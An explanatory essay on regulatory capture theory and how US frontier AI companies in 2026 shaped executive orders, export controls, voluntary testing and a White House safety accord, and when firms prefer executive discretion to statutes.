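# Regulatory capture in AI policy: how leading companies shape executive discretion, and when they prefer it to statutes

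## What are regulatory capture and executive discretion?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's own efforts consistently steer its regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry. Scholars developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, largely to explain why agencies so often seemed to side with the railways and other businesses they oversaw. Executive discretion is a president's or agency's freedom to decide whether, how and against whom to act without new legislation. In the United States, both are relevant to how the government handles frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Congress had passed no general statute on these models by late 2026, so most federal decisions about them came from the White House and a few departments.

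It is hard to tell what AI companies want from executive discretion. On May 21, 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on voluntary government testing of new models after calls from Elon Musk (who runs the developer xAI), Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and others (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Five weeks later, executives at frontier AI companies were complaining that the government restricted models case by case, and their trade association wanted a formal process, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). The apparent reversal is partly because the companies disagreed among themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, had favoured the testing scheme. It is also partly because the kinds of decision open to a government differ greatly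 in how far a company can foresee, influence and contest them.

### What counts as capture

Writers use the term in wider and narrower senses. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed the theory and evidence with an emphasis on utilities, and covered several routes of influence, including job moves between government and industry, giving information to officials, and outright pressure. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, a later survey, borrows his broad definition of regulation, which includes every form of state intervention in the economy. This broad definition is useful for AI, where a call from an official or an export licence decision can matter as much as a formal rule.

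A broad sense of regulation still leaves open when influence has become capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process, or its result, in which regulation repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The definition covers laws as well as their application, so an industry can capture a legislature as well as an agency. Anyone who alleges capture should then be able to supply:

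- a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one specific enough for evidence or argument to prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to explain a good part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss let analysts choose their own measure of the public interest, as long as they state it and defend it. An analyst might use what voters and their representatives have repeatedly chosen, or a cost-benefit analysis. Many arguments about AI policy stall over which measure to use. Someone who puts the American lead over China first will count a delayed release as a public loss, while someone who fears cyberattacks will count early testing as a public gain. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the cancelled order but accept that someone could sincerely think its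 security benefits were small compared with the harm from slower development.

Because capture requires deliberate action, policies that merely happen to suit an industry do not count. George Stigler, whose 1971 article founded the economic theory of capture, held that analysts should infer a regulation's true purpose from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this inference. They repeat the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some. A company may gain from an official's mistake, from coincidence, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well.

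Even an insider's letter may not prove capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal railway regulator, because it would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome and doesn't show whether the commission behaved as he expected.

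This standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss regard the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished airline regulator, as probably the closest American fit, but even there they find the proof of industry action incomplete. They concede their test may miss real cases of capture, but think false alarms are far more common. Missed cases could be a serious problem in AI policy, because the test depends on records of who did what, and private calls leave few.

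Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision. It can fail, and it can move policy towards the public interest, for instance when a company points out that a draft rule would not work. Expert advice is harder to separate from capture, because officials often know less about frontier models than the companies that build them. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats industry participation as an important part of policymaking, and uses the term "capture" when industry co-opts regulation to put private welfare above public welfare.

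Long contact with an industry can bias regulators without any bribe or threat. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviews 39 studies and defines cultural capture by the social and psychological processes that bias regulators' beliefs and behaviour. An official who absorbs an industry's outlook over years of friendly meetings seems to fit this definition even if no company planned it, but Carpenter and Moss's definition would require evidence that companies intended the result.

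Capture also comes in degrees. In what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped or replaced the policy entirely. They call capture corrosive when companies make rules or enforcement less strict than the public interest requires. Older theory focused on the opposite danger, that established companies would obtain rules to keep competitors out. The 17 AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about absent regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals. If they are right, capture in AI will often mean that a rule is never adopted, and an analyst will need a well-argued view of what the rule should have been.

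### The instruments of government

American officials can act on AI companies in several ways, which the table sets out from the most formal to the least.

| Instrument | Who decides | What officials must publish | Who can sue | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | The full text | Anyone whom the law injures, usually on constitutional grounds | Congress repeals or amends it, a court strikes it down, or it expires |
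| Notice-and-comment rule | An agency, using power from a statute | The proposal, then the final rule with reasons | Anyone whom the rule injures, including on the ground that the agency reasoned arbitrarily | A new rulemaking, a court ruling or an act of Congress |
| Executive order | The president | The text, if it has general legal effect | Anyone whom it injures, usually through a suit against the agency that carries it out | Any later president can revoke it at once, and a court can block it |
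| Licence or export-control decision | An agency, usually the Commerce Department for commercial technology | Often nothing about an individual company's case | The company, on narrow grounds, since export law excludes most ordinary court review | The agency changes or withdraws it |
| Guidance | An agency | General statements of policy, with no comment period | Few parties, unless the agency treats the guidance as binding | The agency rewrites or withdraws it |
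| Voluntary commitment | The company, often after talks with officials | Nothing | As a rule nobody, although a broken public promise may count as deception of consumers | The company stops keeping it |
| Private request | An official | Nothing | The company, if it can show coercion | The official drops it or the company refuses |

Notice-and-comment rulemaking is the most regular way for outsiders to take part in an agency's decision. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, and must justify the final version in terms a court can examine, all of which takes time. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a critique of laws written for particular technologies, Dickinson (2026) describes how layers of procedure and legal risk have led agencies to avoid rulemaking and rely on guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent and accountable. An agency may therefore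 choose these informal tools for reasons unrelated to industry pressure.

An executive order can bind private companies only if the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to require disclosures from AI companies. Republicans and the industry saw this as overreach at the time, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Technology groups threatened a challenge, the news outlet NOTUS reported, and Trump revoked Biden's order the day he returned to the presidency. His own order of June 2, 2026, a version of the one he had called off in May, was milder. It directed agencies to speed up the use of AI in cybersecurity and to set up a voluntary framework for working with developers of "covered frontier models",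 according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

Export controls can be much harsher and arrive faster. On June 12 the White House imposed them on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to The Next Web, two weeks later it allowed Anthropic to share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies but kept Fable 5 blocked, without explanation.

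In voluntary arrangements, officials and companies decide between themselves how much the public learns. The White House planned to share the details of its framework for vetting frontier models with only a select group of companies, Fortune (2026) reported in August. But when Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, Trump posted the text on social media. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

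The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the signatories and the White House already interpret it differently. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

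The last row of the table covers requests from officials. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A request has no legal force, but the same government can impose export controls and decides which software it buys, so a company may find it unwise to refuse. A private request can therefore be informal and still powerful enough to delay a product that no published rule covers. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) used the phrase "shadow AI policy" for this mix of export controls, voluntary testing and purchasing guidelines, which gave companies few published standards to plan by.

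### State law and the federal testing centre

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, and an agency can sometimes do so through rules based on a statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone. Carpenter and Moss give the example of two federal regulators whose rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s freed national banks and federal savings institutions from state mortgage laws. They treat such preemption as a possible tool of corrosive capture because it can remove a strict state rule and put little in its place.

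Preemption does not have to weaken the rules, however, because a federal statute can adopt the states' standards and apply them nationally. In June 2026 Semafor reported that a planned bipartisan bill would set federal AI rules reflecting some of the standards of California, Illinois and New York. A company that faces several state laws may find one federal statute attractive even if it is fairly strict, and executive discretion cannot offer quite the same thing.

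The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the federal government's main civilian body for testing frontier models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the department renamed it in 2025. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, in line with Trump's order of September 2026 that agencies write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". The centre is industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, and it also develops guidelines and helps companies write voluntary standards. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. These agreements are voluntary, and the centre has no general power to forbid a release.

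### Incumbents and their differing interests

An incumbent is a company already established in a market. In AI, the incumbents are mainly the leading developers of frontier models and their large suppliers and investors. These groups make money in different ways, and a decision that helps one can hurt another.

Developers sell access to their models, so a delayed release costs them revenue. A developer that is restricted alone also loses customers to its rivals, so each developer has a reason to prefer rules that bind all of them. They still disagree about which rules. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic has proposed a statute that would let regulators block dangerous deployments and would apply only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against even the voluntary testing scheme of May 2026.

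Chip makers such as Nvidia supply many competing developers and gain when demand for computing power grows. Export controls on chips threaten their sales much more directly than tests of finished models do. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out computing power and offer other companies' models to their own customers. They profit when those models spread, but they also have to worry about models that can break into the systems they run. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers. Yet The Next Web reported that the June export controls on Anthropic's models followed a security warning from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury secretary.

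Investors care about the value of their holdings, which may include young companies that would struggle with the fixed costs of compliance. Kahn reported that Sacks, a venture capitalist and political adviser, told Trump in May that voluntary vetting could become a licensing regime and slow releases. His argument may have been sincere, and it also suited investors in fast-growing technology companies. The groups also overlap. Google, for example, builds frontier models, designs chips, runs a cloud business and owns part of Anthropic.

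Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture allows for such divisions, since part of an industry can do the capturing. Anyone who accuses "the AI industry" of capturing a decision therefore has to identify which companies pushed for it and which, like Anthropic and OpenAI in May 2026, wanted a different outcome.

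## How can an industry gain control of its regulator?

Most economic explanations of capture start from the time and money it takes to participate in politics. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise easily, while millions of people who each lose a little usually can't. Mancur Olson, an American economist, described this logic of collective action in 1965, and Stigler based his theory of regulation on it six years later. Other economists then had to explain why industries often get less than they want. Legal scholars also explained how officials who would never take a bribe can still come to favour the companies they oversee.

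### Regulation as a purchase

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler treated regulation as a good that industries demand and politicians supply. Industries want it because a government can lawfully do what no company can, such as take people's money or forbid them to compete. He expected an industry to seek cash subsidies, limits on new entrants, measures that hold back substitutes or promote complementary products, and help fixing prices. In his example, butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

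Cash can be the least attractive form of government help for an industry, because newcomers may claim a share of it. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. He reckoned that refiners would have valued $2.5 billion in cash just as highly, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery.

Politicians supply regulation in return for votes and resources, including campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. If a representative refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will back a more obliging opponent. Competition between parties limits what politicians can demand, since an industry can turn to a party that asks for less. Stigler expected a party without serious rivals to invite requests for protection and to demand more for granting them.

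Such a bargain can survive in a democracy, even though the losers usually outnumber the winners, because each winner may gain enough to justify paying for lobbying. Suppose a proposed rule would give five firms $200 million each and cost 130 million households $10 each. The firms would gain $1 billion and the households would lose $1.3 billion, a net loss of $300 million. Suppose also that a $20 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of the rule being adopted by 20 percentage points. Any one of the firms could pay for the whole campaign and still expect a profit, because an extra 20 per cent chance of $200 million is worth $40 million.

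The households could fund an equally effective campaign against the rule for about 15 cents each, and each would save $2 on average. But a household gets this saving whether or not it contributes, and its own 15 cents would not noticeably change the outcome. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Most households would not even learn about the rule, since an hour spent studying it could easily cost them more than the $10 at stake. The five firms may also try to free-ride on one another, but each has enough at stake to make a deal worthwhile.

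Stigler took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers have this advantage. ProMarket (2021), an online magazine published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, credits the idea with shaping general theories of regulation for the next two decades. Stigler was more cautious: he admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave, and he thought that the smallest industries were usually shut out of politics because they had too little to offer.

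Dickinson applies the same reasoning to technology law, where he expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. The five firms in the example, however, all want the same rule. When frontier developers disagree, as they did over the testing order of May 2026, several well-organised camps compete. Olson's logic explains why the public is not among them, but it does not predict which companies will win.

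Stigler's own evidence was mixed. His best case was the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. The limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long enough that trucks competed only weakly, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern for the roads does not easily explain that difference. But it would explain the effect of road quality, since officials who wanted to protect the highways would also have allowed heavier trucks on good roads.

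He also tested whether larger or more urban occupations had obtained state licensing earlier. Across 11 occupations, nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. He acknowledged that the results were "not robust". The legal scholar Richard Posner, in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the wider research behind it.

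### Why industry seldom gets everything

In 1976 Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, argued that an industry gets only part of what it wants from its regulator. In his model, an official sets a price to win as much political support as possible. A higher price increases the industry's profits and so wins its support, but it loses support among voters. The official therefore raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support among voters as it would gain from the industry.

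In symbols, let p be the price, π(p) the industry's profit at that price, and M(p, π) the official's support. M falls as p rises and increases with π. At the official's best price,

M_π · π′(p) = −M_p

where M_π is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit and M_p is the (negative) effect of a higher price on voters. Both M_π and −M_p are positive, so π′(p) must be positive too, which means that profit would still rise if the price went up a little. The official has therefore stopped short of the price that a monopolist would choose. Close to the monopoly price, a small cut costs the industry almost nothing but still pleases voters, so an official who needs both groups will always make it.

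Stigler had noticed some limits on an industry's control of its regulator. When the government shared out oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent, because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. Regulatory procedure also costs money and lets in powerful outsiders, such as towns that want to keep an unprofitable railway line. Peltzman went further and made compromise the normal result. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he still defended Stigler's broad insight in a later essay but stated it less absolutely.

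*A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) focuses on the groups that compete for an official's favour. A group's success depends on its size, how efficiently it produces political pressure and the policy's deadweight cost, which is the value the policy destroys rather than transfers. In the invented example, this cost is $300 million. If the rule were more wasteful, so that the five firms gained only $500 million while households still lost $1.3 billion, the firms would have half as much reason to lobby. If the extra waste fell on households instead, they would have more reason to resist. Becker concluded that the same competition can lead governments both to correct market failures and to favour the politically powerful.

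This theory is fairly hopeful, but it assumes that the losers can organise. A household that ignores a loss of $10 will probably ignore a loss of $15. If households never form a group, waste can restrain the policy only by reducing what the firms gain from it.

### An agency that can hide what it knows

Stigler, Peltzman and Becker said little about why a legislature would tolerate an agency that serves industry. The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole answered that the agency has information the legislature lacks. Their working paper *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published in revised form in 1991) describes a legislature (Congress), an agency and a monopoly firm.

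The firm's cost depends on its technology, which may be efficient or inefficient, and on how hard its managers work to save money. Congress can see the final cost but not the reasons for it. An efficient firm can therefore pretend to be inefficient, reach the cost that Congress expects of an inefficient firm with less effort, and keep the difference. Let ψ(e) be the burden on managers of making effort e, and let Δβ be the cost advantage of the better technology. If Congress asks effort e of an inefficient firm, an efficient firm that imitates it gains

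Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ).

Economists call this gain an information rent. The firm earns it only because Congress does not know which technology it has.

Congress employs the agency to learn about the firm's technology. Sometimes the agency obtains proof, and sometimes it learns nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and report that it found none. An inefficient firm has no rent to protect, so it doesn't care what the agency reports. But if the firm is efficient and the agency has proof, an honest report would eliminate the firm's whole rent, so the firm is willing to pay the agency to hide the proof.

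Hidden favours are risky and clumsy, so the firm has to spend more than a dollar to give officials something they value at a dollar. Suppose the rent is $50 million and each dollar's worth of favours costs the firm $1.25. The firm can then offer favours worth at most $40 million to the officials. Congress can match this by paying the agency $40 million more when it delivers proof than when it reports nothing. The agency then reports honestly and the firm pays no bribe.

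That reward is expensive, so Congress also tries to shrink the rent. It can require less cost-cutting from an inefficient firm and reimburse more of its expenses, which makes it less profitable for an efficient firm to pose as an inefficient one. If the rent fell to $25 million, the necessary reward would fall to $20 million. But this harms the public in another way, because an inefficient firm under such a contract makes less effort, produces less and charges more.

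Laffont and Tirole compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, with the rules that a government adopts to prevent collusion making up the larger part. No bribes are paid in their model, but the threat of capture still makes regulation worse. The efficient firm can also lose, because Congress leaves it a smaller rent than it would if the firm could not bribe anyone.

They then add an environmental group that wants the firm to produce less because production causes pollution. This group also benefits if the agency hides proof that the firm is efficient, because Congress sets weaker incentives when it knows less, and the firm then produces less. As long as the country cannot do without the firm's product, a better-organised environmental group increases the firm's rent. If Congress could close an inefficient firm, the group's pressure might instead lead Congress to choose that policy,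 which would leave the firm with no rent.

Consumers who want more output have no influence in the model, because they gain from an honest report and the agency's only power is to conceal information. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991), the published version, states in its abstract the general result that a group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation. In Becker's account, by contrast, waste weakens the groups that profit from it.

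The model depends on strong assumptions. One is that Congress cares only about social welfare, which Laffont and Tirole call "clearly an oversimplification". They chose Congress as the agency's overseer partly because they thought the president had little actual control over the bureaucracy. In 2026, however, the White House itself made many of the important decisions on frontier AI policy, so a company with access to the president may not need the agency to stay silent. Real governments also rarely pay officials large sums for revealing evidence, so they probably rely more on reducing what is at stake in an agency's report.

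### Influence without a bribe

Laffont and Tirole use "bribe" for anything an official values, and they say payments of money are uncommon. The other inducements they list are the hope of a job, friendship, an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public, and pressure through elected politicians who receive campaign money. These all appeal to an official's interests or loyalties, but an industry can also prevail by controlling what officials have to read.

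*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how an industry can gain control of its regulator in notice-and-comment rulemaking. The law requires an agency to consider everything participants submit, but doesn't limit how much they can send. Appeal courts, by contrast, restrict the length of briefs and sometimes the type size. Court rulings also encourage participants to submit too much rather than too little. A company with plenty of lawyers and engineers can therefore send letters, technical memoranda and petitions throughout the life of a rule.

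Every extra document makes taking part more expensive. Public interest groups have less money and find it hard to explain technical details to their donors, so some drop out. Officials are left with a one-sided record and face threats of lawsuits mostly from industry. They may resist many of industry's demands, but Wagner argues that the pressure probably affects at least some of the choices in the final rule. Under a tight deadline, even committed officials may be relieved to let industry write the text.

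Wagner calls the result information capture. It can affect officials determined to resist industry, and it can happen even when companies don't plan to overwhelm anyone. Unplanned cases would fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent. Wagner's examples come mainly from pollution rules at the Environmental Protection Agency, and the mechanism depends on procedures that a private call to the White House avoids. But officials making informal decisions in a hurry may also depend on a company's own account of its product, with no means of checking it.

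Companies can also influence how officials see the world. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the classic theory, in which some groups win because they organise more easily, with newer theories in which an industry persuades its regulators to think as it does. According to *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), regulators are more likely to accept the views of people they regard as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. These categories often overlap. For example, an official may have gone to the same law school as a bank's lawyer, admire her success and meet her at their children's school.

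Kwak supports this with experiments, most of them unrelated to government. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another experiment, people offered more money to players labelled "stars". They believed the label reflected scores in a trivia quiz, but the researchers had in effect assigned it at random. These studies show that group membership and status can affect behaviour without any material reward, but not how much they affect a trained regulator who has to defend a decision in writing.

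Kwak's main example from government is a 1992 lawsuit in which Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees that she believed broke state law. While the case was under way, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that Citibank had to follow only the rules of South Dakota, where it had placed its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. The regulator may have favoured the bank, but Kwak acknowledges that it might also have reached its view by interpreting the statute. There was also a plausible argument that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper.

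Because such arguments are usually available, Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. This seriously weakens the theory, since almost any decision that favors the industry could seem to confirm it. He replies that a government that guards only against bribery leaves every other kind of influence unchecked. That is a good reason to take precautions, but not to assume that a particular official was captured.

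The revolving door gives an industry both material and cultural influence over its regulator. An official who hopes to work in the industry later has a reason not to offend it. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that an officer who controlled contractors too strictly might damage his chances of a second career. Kwak adds that people who move between an agency and a bank can come to see the two as one community. In 2010, when the staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, an executive there mistook a bank regulator for a member of the bureau, and the regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak also reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010.

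Yet the prospect of an industry job may also make officials more rigorous, because companies may want to hire people who have shown that they understand the rules and can enforce them. Strict limits on later employment can also make it harder to recruit experts, because the people who know an industry best often work in it, and some of them would refuse a government job that kept them from going back. This problem is likely to be especially serious in AI, where much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies that build them.

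### Deregulation and other objections

Capture theory fit events poorly in the years after Peltzman's article. Congress removed most economic controls on airlines in 1978 and loosened those on trucking in 1980. Stigler had used both industries to show how regulators protect established companies. The Civil Aeronautics Board had admitted no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938, and the number of licensed interstate trucking firms had fallen steadily while their traffic grew enormously. The theory does not easily explain why these industries lost their protection, since most large airlines opposed deregulation, as did the trucking companies and the drivers' union.

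Peltzman replied in 1989 that regulation can use up the gains that once made it worth defending. Airlines that could not compete on price, for example, competed by adding flights, which left more seats empty and raised their costs. As profits shrank, the industry had less reason to defend regulation. Becker's theory has a similar implication, because rising waste weakens the winners' support for regulation and strengthens the losers' opposition. But this explanation works less well for trucking, where licensed companies and their drivers still had a great deal to lose when Congress deregulated the industry. The explanation is also nearly circular unless the analyst measures the remaining gains before the industry loses its protection.

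Stigler's theory also does not easily explain the environmental and workplace safety laws of the 1970s, which imposed large costs on well-organised industries for the benefit of a scattered public. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, as summarised by Wagner, argued that when a policy has many small winners and a few large losers, capture is likely unless a skilled political entrepreneur takes up the public's cause. Such a person can turn a neglected issue into one that politicians dare not ignore. This helps explain why the public sometimes wins, but makes the theory less predictive, because nobody knows in advance when an entrepreneur will appear.

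Critics have therefore aimed mainly at the scope of Stigler's claim. He wrote that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" and treated burdensome regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, as an exception. A retrospective essay in ProMarket lists this overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses but still defends the article's lasting value. The article's reputation may have made the claim look even broader. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

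Officials sometimes favour a company to protect their own reputations. In a model by the economist Clare Leaver, regulators know that a company will complain loudly if they treat it too harshly. A company that receives an overly generous decision has no reason to complain, so that mistake stays hidden. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* explains that this steadily biases regulators towards generosity, and that the bias grows as they care more about their careers. Leaver also built a version with bribes to compare the two explanations. Both can produce the same lenient decision, but a ban on gifts and industry jobs would do little about an official who wants to avoid a public fight.

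## When would a company prefer executive discretion to a statute?

A company that wants a favourable policy can seek a statute or a discretionary decision by executive officials. The discretionary decision is usually easier to get and may be worth more while it lasts, but a statute normally lasts longer. Which is better for the company depends largely on its standing with the people in power and on what law Congress would otherwise pass.

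### What a company can gain from discretion

A bill usually has to get through committees in both houses of Congress, win a majority in the House and 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto. Opponents can stop it at any of these steps. If a bill had an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each of five steps, it would become law only about one time in three. Many executive decisions, by contrast, need the agreement of only the president or a few senior officials. A handful of executives and advisers were enough to stop the testing order of May 2026.

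Supporters of a bill also have to make concessions to win votes. A company that only has to persuade an official can avoid bargaining with its opponents, who may not know that a decision is coming.

American officials made a great deal of policy in this way during the financial crisis of 2008. Two law professors, Steven Davidoff (now Davidoff Solomon) and David Zaring, called it "regulation by deal" in a 2009 article. The abstract of a draft, reprinted in the blog post *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*, describes a government team, many of them investment bankers, who rescued one firm at a time and cared more about completing the latest deal than about consistency. The two professors thought the team was constrained by the law, stretching its legal powers but never quite breaking it. The blogger thought the executive branch and the Federal Reserve had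 instead exploited gaps in the law. If the blogger was right, a firm's fate depended even more on its standing with officials.

The terms of the 2008 bailouts varied widely from firm to firm (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring, *The Dealmaking State*, 2016). The government put up $30 billion to support the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns to JPMorgan. It made shareholders of the insurer AIG hand over most of the company, but let shareholders of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac keep part of their stake when it took control of them. A general rule would normally have applied the same terms to the whole industry.

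Executive discretion can be worth more to a company than a lenient law because officials can use it to favour that company alone. A lenient law also helps the company's rivals, so each firm is tempted to leave the lobbying to the others. An exemption for one firm leaves its rivals restricted, so that firm can take their customers and has good reason to pay for the lobbying itself. Congress can also help a single company, as it did in 1979 when it approved a rescue of the carmaker Chrysler, but it has to do so in public.

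Deals often attract little scrutiny until it is too late to change them. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring point out in *Transactional Administration* (2018) that during the crisis, the government disclosed each deal only after concluding it, so nobody could object in advance. Few outsiders can then show the injury required to sue. A rival that lost business might be able to, but it may prefer to stay on good terms with the government and ask for its own deal.

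Officials can also revise a deal quickly, which is useful when the product changes as fast as frontier models do. But they can revise it against the company's interests too. In 2012 the government rewrote its agreement with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac so that nearly all their profits went to the Treasury, and shareholders sued.

Deals worked fairly well in the financial crisis. By January 2017 the government had paid out $623 billion in bailouts and received about $698 billion back, although this comparison ignores the risk the government had taken. Courts in New York and Delaware declined to interfere with the sale of Bear Stearns, and judges became more willing to intervene only as the emergency passed. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring are much more doubtful about deals as an everyday way to govern. They expect companies to find the resulting obligations burdensome, and think that fear of reprisal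 may stop a company from suing. One of their examples is Trump's 2016 agreement, as president-elect, with the air-conditioner maker Carrier, which promised to keep jobs in the United States in return for local tax breaks. The *New York Times* attributed that agreement in a headline to a "mix of threat and incentive".

Governments have their own reasons to prefer discretion. Howell and Lewis (2002) observe that presidents who cannot persuade Congress to create an agency often create one themselves. In January 2017 Trump ordered agencies to eliminate two regulations for every new one and to add no net regulatory costs that year. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring argue that such orders made rulemaking so onerous that agencies that wanted to achieve something almost had to use deals. An informal arrangement is therefore weak evidence that a company asked for one.

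### Why a group may still want a law

William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1975 that interest groups value statutes because they last. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a benefit of $30 million a year is worth about $52 million today if it lasts two years and $300 million if it lasts for ever. A group would therefore pay little for a law that the next Congress could easily undo. But the hurdles that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. Landes and Posner thought independent judges add further protection. If judges read a statute as its original legislature intended, the benefit can last long after the law's sponsors have left office.

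A company benefits from a durable law whatever the framers of the Constitution intended when they made federal judges independent. The airlines' legal protection from competition, for example, lasted 40 years. Critics of Landes and Posner's theory argue that the framers made judges independent for the sake of good government, and that some of the evidence for the theory has other explanations.

Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes, summarises and quotes the political scientist Terry Moe's 1989 chapter on what groups do when they fear losing power. A group that dominates policy today may not after the next election, so it tries to put its policy out of its successors' reach. It can write detailed instructions into the statute, give the work to professionals who will resist political interference, limit the number of political appointees and let courts supervise the agency. These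 measures make the agency harder for the group itself to steer, but the group accepts that because its opponents could otherwise steer the agency too.

The opponents usually get something too, since the bill needs votes. They ask for an agency that politicians can easily influence, and for procedures that let them appeal and delay. Moe's examples include the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator of workplace safety. Unions obtained awkward provisions to force it to act, and business obtained a fragmented structure that made action difficult. Moe thought these first choices about an agency's structure usually last longer and matter more than later ones. A company that would rather have no law therefore has good reason to help draft a bill that looks likely to pass.

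Moe also thought that presidents are less open to special interests than legislators are, because voters and historians expect them to govern well. If he was right, companies should be wary of relying on a president's favour. The events of 2026 fit this view only in part. Trump listened to technology executives in May, but three weeks later his White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

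De Figueiredo (2000) objects that theories of this kind overlook how much groups differ in their electoral prospects. A group that expects to win most elections can tolerate an occasional reversal, while one that rarely wins may have only one chance to lock in its policy. The same reasoning applies to companies' political ties. A company on good terms with both parties may lose little when the presidency changes hands, but one that depends on a single party, or on a personal friendship with the president, should be much keener to turn its gains into law.

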